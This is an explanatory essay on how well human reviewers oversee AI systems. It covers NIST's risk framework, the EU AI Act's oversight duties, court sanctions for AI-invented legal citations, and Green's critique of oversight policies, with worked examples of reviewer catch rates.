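Monitoring under MEASURE 2.4 could reveal a decline like the one that few participants noticed in the heart-sound trial. MANAGE 2.4 then calls for someone with the authority to switch the system off, as Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alerts. But MEASURE 2.4 covers the AI system and its components, so it could miss reviewers growing tired or careless while the model stays just as accurate. The framework does mention tracking measurements of "human-AI configurations", its term for the ways people and AI systems share work, without specifying what to measure.

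In Appendix C of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST accepts that some systems, such as those that compress video, may need no human oversight, while others require it. It asks organisations to define who does what, since an AI may make a decision itself, pass it to an expert or give the expert a second opinion. NIST also warns that a person and an AI together can make more biased decisions than either would alone, though a well-organised team can do better than both.

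In 2023, NIST called in Appendix C for further study of how far people have the power and incentive to challenge an AI's output. It also suggested collecting data on how often people overrule AI systems and why. Such data would have been useful at Penda Health in Kenya, where the published results did not include clinicians' reasons for not following good advice.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. One of the risks in the profile, "Human-AI Configuration", covers automation bias and over-reliance, as well as aversion to algorithms, which can lead people to reject good output. It also includes treating a system as if it were human and becoming emotionally entangled with it. These problems need different remedies. Making a chatbot sound less human might reduce emotional attachment, but it would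 do little for a lawyer who fails to check the chatbot's citations.

### No required level of oversight

The framework lists most of what an organisation should document. An organisation that followed all seven provisions carefully would know where its system is reliable, who checks it and who can turn it off. But NIST sets no threshold for adequate oversight and describes no way to test whether reviewers catch errors.

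Suppose two hospitals use the same diagnostic AI, and each has a written policy that a doctor reviews every result. Doctors catch 60% of the AI's errors at one hospital and 15% at the other. Both hospitals can say they have defined, assessed and documented their oversight, because "assessed" could mean measuring the catch rate or merely confirming that doctors sign the form.

This omission is odd because Schwartz and colleagues, in NIST's own report on bias a year earlier, had rejected the assumption that people can oversee an AI adequately just because they are human. They found that human overseers fall short of optimistic expectations unless an organisation's procedures and culture strongly support them. They also noted that a subject expert, such as a doctor, may have no training in supervising a system that somebody else designed. An organisation could therefore satisfy the wording of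 MAP 3.5 with the kind of oversight that Schwartz and colleagues expected to fail.

NIST's framework deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use, the law and the organisation's own priorities. A single required catch rate for video compression, exam marking and cancer diagnosis, for example, would make no sense. Organisations should define a reasonable level of risk themselves where no established guidelines exist.

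This is a good argument against a universal number, but not against a common method for finding the right one. The earlier rule for when review is worthwhile can supply such a method. It depends on the system's accuracy (*p*), the share of errors that reviewers correct (*d*) and the share of right answers that they spoil (*f*). If leaving an error in place is *w* times as harmful as spoiling a right answer, review does more good than harm only if

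*d* > *pf* / [*w*(1 − *p*)].

If reviewers spoil 3% of right answers, the lowest useful catch rate varies greatly with the setting:

| System's accuracy | Errors equally harmful (*w* = 1) | Uncorrected error ten times as harmful (*w* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 57% | 6% |
| 99% | No catch rate is high enough | 30% |

These break-even points leave out the cost of reviewers' time, so an organisation may reasonably demand more. They support NIST's view that context matters, since the same reviewers could be valuable in one setting and harmful in another. But the formula requires *d* and *f*, and the framework does not specifically call for either. Without choosing any numbers itself, NIST could ask organisations to measure both with seeded errors, as a hospital might with old cases, and to state in advance what result would make them change their review process.

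Seeding also takes time, which a small firm may not have, and NIST intends the framework for organisations of all sizes. The framework notes that ground truth may not exist or may be unavailable. An organisation can't count the errors its analysts miss if several answers are defensible. In that case, it could give different reviewers different suggestions and measure how closely their choices follow them, as the farm trial did. Small firms and low-risk uses would still benefit from a few test cases a year.

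A larger weakness is that the framework is voluntary. An organisation can apply some provisions and leave out others, so a company that says it uses the AI RMF may have skipped those on human oversight. Its customers should ask which provisions it applied and what it found. NIST also had no evidence in 2023 that the framework makes AI systems safer or more trustworthy. It left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to carry out their own.

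### The framework in late 2026

NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 the online version still had a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST had previously planned a formal review by 2028. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

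None of the seven provisions on reliance mentions the subjects that the Action Plan told NIST to remove, so NIST could leave them unchanged. GOVERN 3.2, a related provision on defining people's roles in overseeing AI, may need a different heading because its current one is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST could easily rewrite the heading and keep the provision. It is harder to predict whether NIST will keep the concept of systemic bias, because it depends on some social groups being at a disadvantage, but the Action Plan's list does not include bias itself.

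NIST's vocabulary has also changed. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. By November, NIST (2026) was using "Super Intelligence (SI)" in a draft report on attacks against AI systems. A NIST document with "SI" in its title is therefore not necessarily about machines more capable than people.

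NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on another draft, also uses the new term. "Uplift" usually means how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Measuring uplift requires testing people as well as models, which is a step towards testing reviewers. But people can improve on average and still oversee the AI poorly. If an AI helps them on 95 cases and misleads them on five, they may do much better overall and still miss all of its errors.

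NIST's newest testing programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, concentrates on models. The voluntary programme began in July 2026, and its initial tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It tests every model on the same data with the same metrics, and NIST keeps the data from developers so that models are not trained on it. A hospital or police force would still have to test a model on its own cases and find out whether its staff notice when the model is wrong.

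The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that NIST calls the TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The method helps organisations design assessments around their own aims instead of relying on one test for everyone. The assessments are meant for AI systems, but a school district assessing its AI exam marker could also test its teachers by adding deliberately wrong marks and counting how many they correct.

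## Rules that require a person to check

NIST's framework is voluntary, but some laws oblige people to check an AI's work. The European Union's AI Act will require the makers and users of certain systems to arrange human oversight in advance. Courts mostly let lawyers use AI as they wish, then punish those who file something false.

### Oversight designed into the system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main oversight duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices, in which AI can also be high-risk. Under the Act, the maker of a system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is its deployer.

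Article 14 mainly concerns providers. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee the system must be able to:

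- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

The duty on automation bias is the weakest of these because it concerns awareness rather than behaviour. A provider could arguably meet it with an on-screen warning. A warning alone is unlikely to achieve much, since the doctors in Pakistan who did worse with ChatGPT's flawed advice had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

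Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so.

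"Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but Article 26 sets no maximum caseload. Suppose a bank gives a well-trained loan officer full authority to overrule the AI, but assigns the officer 400 AI-scored applications to review in an eight-hour day. That leaves only 72 seconds for each, and the bank's paperwork might not reveal the problem. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

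### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces caught on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

As with two AI models, a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, both confirm only 9% when their errors are independent, but 30% when the second always repeats the first's verdict. Under the rule, reviewers also reject more true matches. If each independently rejects 5%, the pair rejects almost 10%.

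The two reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes, because face-recognition software picks out people who look alike and both reviewers may be comparing the same two photographs. The second reviewer should at least not know the first one's verdict. But recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one reviewer to be the system's operator, who may already have formed a view.

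The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### When the duties begin

Neither article applies yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

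| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Some products may end up with different rules altogether. The Commission can limit Article 14 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it will write the requirements for AI in machinery into separate machinery law.

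Many systems will be exempt for longer. Unless it is intended for public authorities, a system that reaches the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2032 without meeting Article 14, and its customers would have no duties under Article 26.

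This exemption is based on the system's design, but distribution shift can make a system less reliable even if its design stays the same. A hiring system, for example, could get worse as applicants start to write their CVs with AI.

A related duty on AI literacy has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

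### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

Lawyers were already responsible for what they filed, so courts could deal with invented citations without a new law. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

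In June 2023 Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name was on an invented opinion. He punished them largely for how they behaved after the problem came to light. Asking ChatGPT for the opinions was a kind of check, but it could not expose the error because ChatGPT had made it.

Some courts have since become much harsher. In March 2026 a US federal appeals court ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs. Judge Bush wrote in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* that their briefs cited non-existent cases, misrepresented the record and cited real cases for points those cases did not discuss. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court did not expressly find that the lawyers had used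 AI. It held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its origin. This wording is sensible because nobody has to prove which tool produced the mistake.

Lawyers can also lose their right to practise. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

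### What the count of cases measures

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, finds the cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of them involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

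A case normally enters the database only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes a few exceptions. The database therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and those that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

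The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The first 54 days of the fourth quarter had 117, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and does not consider invented citations a major problem overall.

Better models probably explain some of the fall, and judges may also have stopped writing about a mistake that no longer surprises them. But the newest figures are likely to rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If decisions were spread evenly over the second quarter, the quarterly figures imply only about 700 decisions in that period, so many of the additions were probably older decisions found late.

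### Why people still file them

Anyone can check for free whether a US case exists. Hicks describes a tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that takes a user from a citation to the case. Its version for developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Yet people have kept citing non-existent cases for more than three years after the *Mata* decision made the mistake famous. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, the programmer Willison (2025) recalls suspecting in 2023 that the publicity would keep many lawyers from making similar mistakes, and calls that assumption naive.

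Ignorance can't explain every failure to check AI output. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who used AI to revise a brief and did not verify its citations. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

Some people may not realise they have something to check. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented case, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A lawyer who thinks of ChatGPT as the risky tool may be less careful with a search engine. Specialist products can mislead people too. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.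 Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer who pays for such a tool has an understandable reason to trust it.

Checking can also fail when several people handle a brief, because each may assume that someone else has read the cases. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

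Fines alone may not give lawyers enough reason to check their citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour needs two minutes per citation to confirm that the case exists, so checking them all costs $200. If 1% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case and courts catch half of those, a $5,000 fine costs the lawyer an average of $25 per unchecked brief, and a $15,000 fine costs $75. A lawyer who thought only about fines would skip the check, and one who had filed fifty AI-assisted briefs without trouble might believe the risk was even lower. Legal fees, suspension and lost clients make carelessness more expensive, but the client and the court still bear some of the harm.

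Fines have even less effect on people without a lawyer, many of whom can't afford to hire one. They may not know how to look up a case, and they have no law licence to lose.

Invented citations also appear in scientific papers, where no opposing lawyer has a reason to look for them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

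### Real cases that don't support the argument

Confirming that a case exists is cheap, but confirming that it supports the argument is not. If reading each of the 20 cases properly took half an hour, the full check would take ten hours and cost $3,000. Hicks separates the errors by what can catch them:

| Error | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free citation search |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
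| A later court has overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, a tool that tracks what later courts did |
| The argument gives up a point the client could have won | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The Delaware lawyer corrected only the obvious error. After the opposing side objected to invented quotations, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, which were more serious. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500, according to Brinsa.

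These errors may matter more as models improve. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. A judge who sees only real citations has less reason to be suspicious. If courts mainly punish invented citations, lawyers will have much more reason to run a citation search than to read the cases.

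According to the UNC Law Library, Florida's amended court rules require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. A signature should make it harder for the signer to blame someone else, but it doesn't prove that the signer opened the cases. Courts could catch most invented citations more directly by running a search on every filing as it arrives. Because no database is complete, they would have to investigate a missing case rather than treat it as proof of fraud.

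### Green's objection to oversight rules

Invented citations are unusually easy to prove because anyone can search for the source in a free database, but an official reviewing an algorithm's advice on whether someone is committing benefit fraud can't look up the right answer that way. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems and argued that most rest on an untested assumption that people can do this.

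In Green's view, the evidence suggests that people are bad at overseeing algorithms, as many of the trials with doctors also found. Green concludes that oversight policies not only fail to help but also make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that could not otherwise defend using an unreliable algorithm can promise that a person will have the final say. When the system harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the person overseeing it.

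An invented example shows how a check can catch errors and still leave people worse off. A welfare agency's staff wrongly stop the benefits of 500 eligible people a year. A new algorithm would wrongly stop the benefits of 1,000, so the agency adopts it only with human review. Reviewers catch 20% of the mistakes, which spares 200 people, but 800 still lose their benefits, 300 more than before. Reviewers would have to catch half of the mistakes to match the old system.

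Green therefore wants to put the burden of proof on institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. In the example, the agency would have to test its reviewers, and a catch rate of 20% would stop the project.

The evidence would have to come from realistic conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A test that gives staff ten minutes per case would be weak evidence of how well they review cases in an office that gives them one minute.

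One objection is that this standard could block useful systems. Agencies seldom have to prove that their existing procedures work, and those procedures may be worse. If the welfare agency's staff had been wrongly stopping 900 people's benefits instead of 500, the algorithm with its weak review would have spared 100 people a year. The system should therefore be compared with what the agency does now, not with perfection. Public approval also takes time, and that delay is easier to justify for a system that decides who gets benefits than for one that sorts incoming mail.

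### What a named person is still good for

Defenders of human oversight can also reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. If a named official is responsible for a decision, the person affected knows whom to ask for reasons, and a court or manager knows whom to question. The official can also hear an appeal. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions and have a person intervene.

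An appeal can succeed even if the first review was useless, because the applicant can supply information that neither the AI nor the reviewer had. For example, a claimant whose benefits have stopped can produce a payslip that was missing from the file. Article 26's duty to tell people about the system helps, since someone who doesn't know an AI was involved may not think to question its data. But appeals help only the people who make them, and a claimant may go without money for months before winning.

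Responsibility also needs to come with some control. The local counsel in Delaware accepted responsibility for a brief that had arrived too late to check properly. That made the professional rules enforceable against a named lawyer but did not keep the invented authorities out of court. A loan officer with 72 seconds for each application would be in a similar position.

The reply is a good reason to keep a person responsible for decisions, but it does not answer Green's objection about safety. An agency can appoint someone to explain and reconsider its decisions without claiming that this person makes the algorithm reliable, but if it does claim that, it should have to produce the evidence.

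### What each rule can verify

The rules differ in what an inspector or a judge could establish from them:

| Rule | Was there a reviewer? | Did the reviewer check? | Does the check catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | Yes, from the deployer's records | Perhaps, if the logs record what reviewers did | Not from the assignment or logs alone |
| Two-person rule in Article 14 | Yes | Two recorded confirmations suggest it | No |
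| Sanctions for invented citations | Yes, the person who signed | An invented case shows that any check failed | Only in the cases that come to light |
| Green's proposal | Yes | Yes, during the tests | Yes, if the tests resemble the real work |

Logs can show how often reviewers overrode a system, but not whether they overrode it on the right cases. To check that, an inspector needs cases with known answers.

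The AI Act could still come to require such evidence. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", which a regulator could read as a requirement about results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that this requirement is hard to check with traditional compliance testing. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but has no equally direct way to test whether a person is aware of automation bias.

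Because the standards are late, the EU can still use them to settle the matter before December 2027. They could require a provider to test reviewers with planted errors and report the results and the time allowed for each case. A deployer whose staff have less time or training than those tested would then know that the results may not apply to them, and could repeat the test with its own reviewers.
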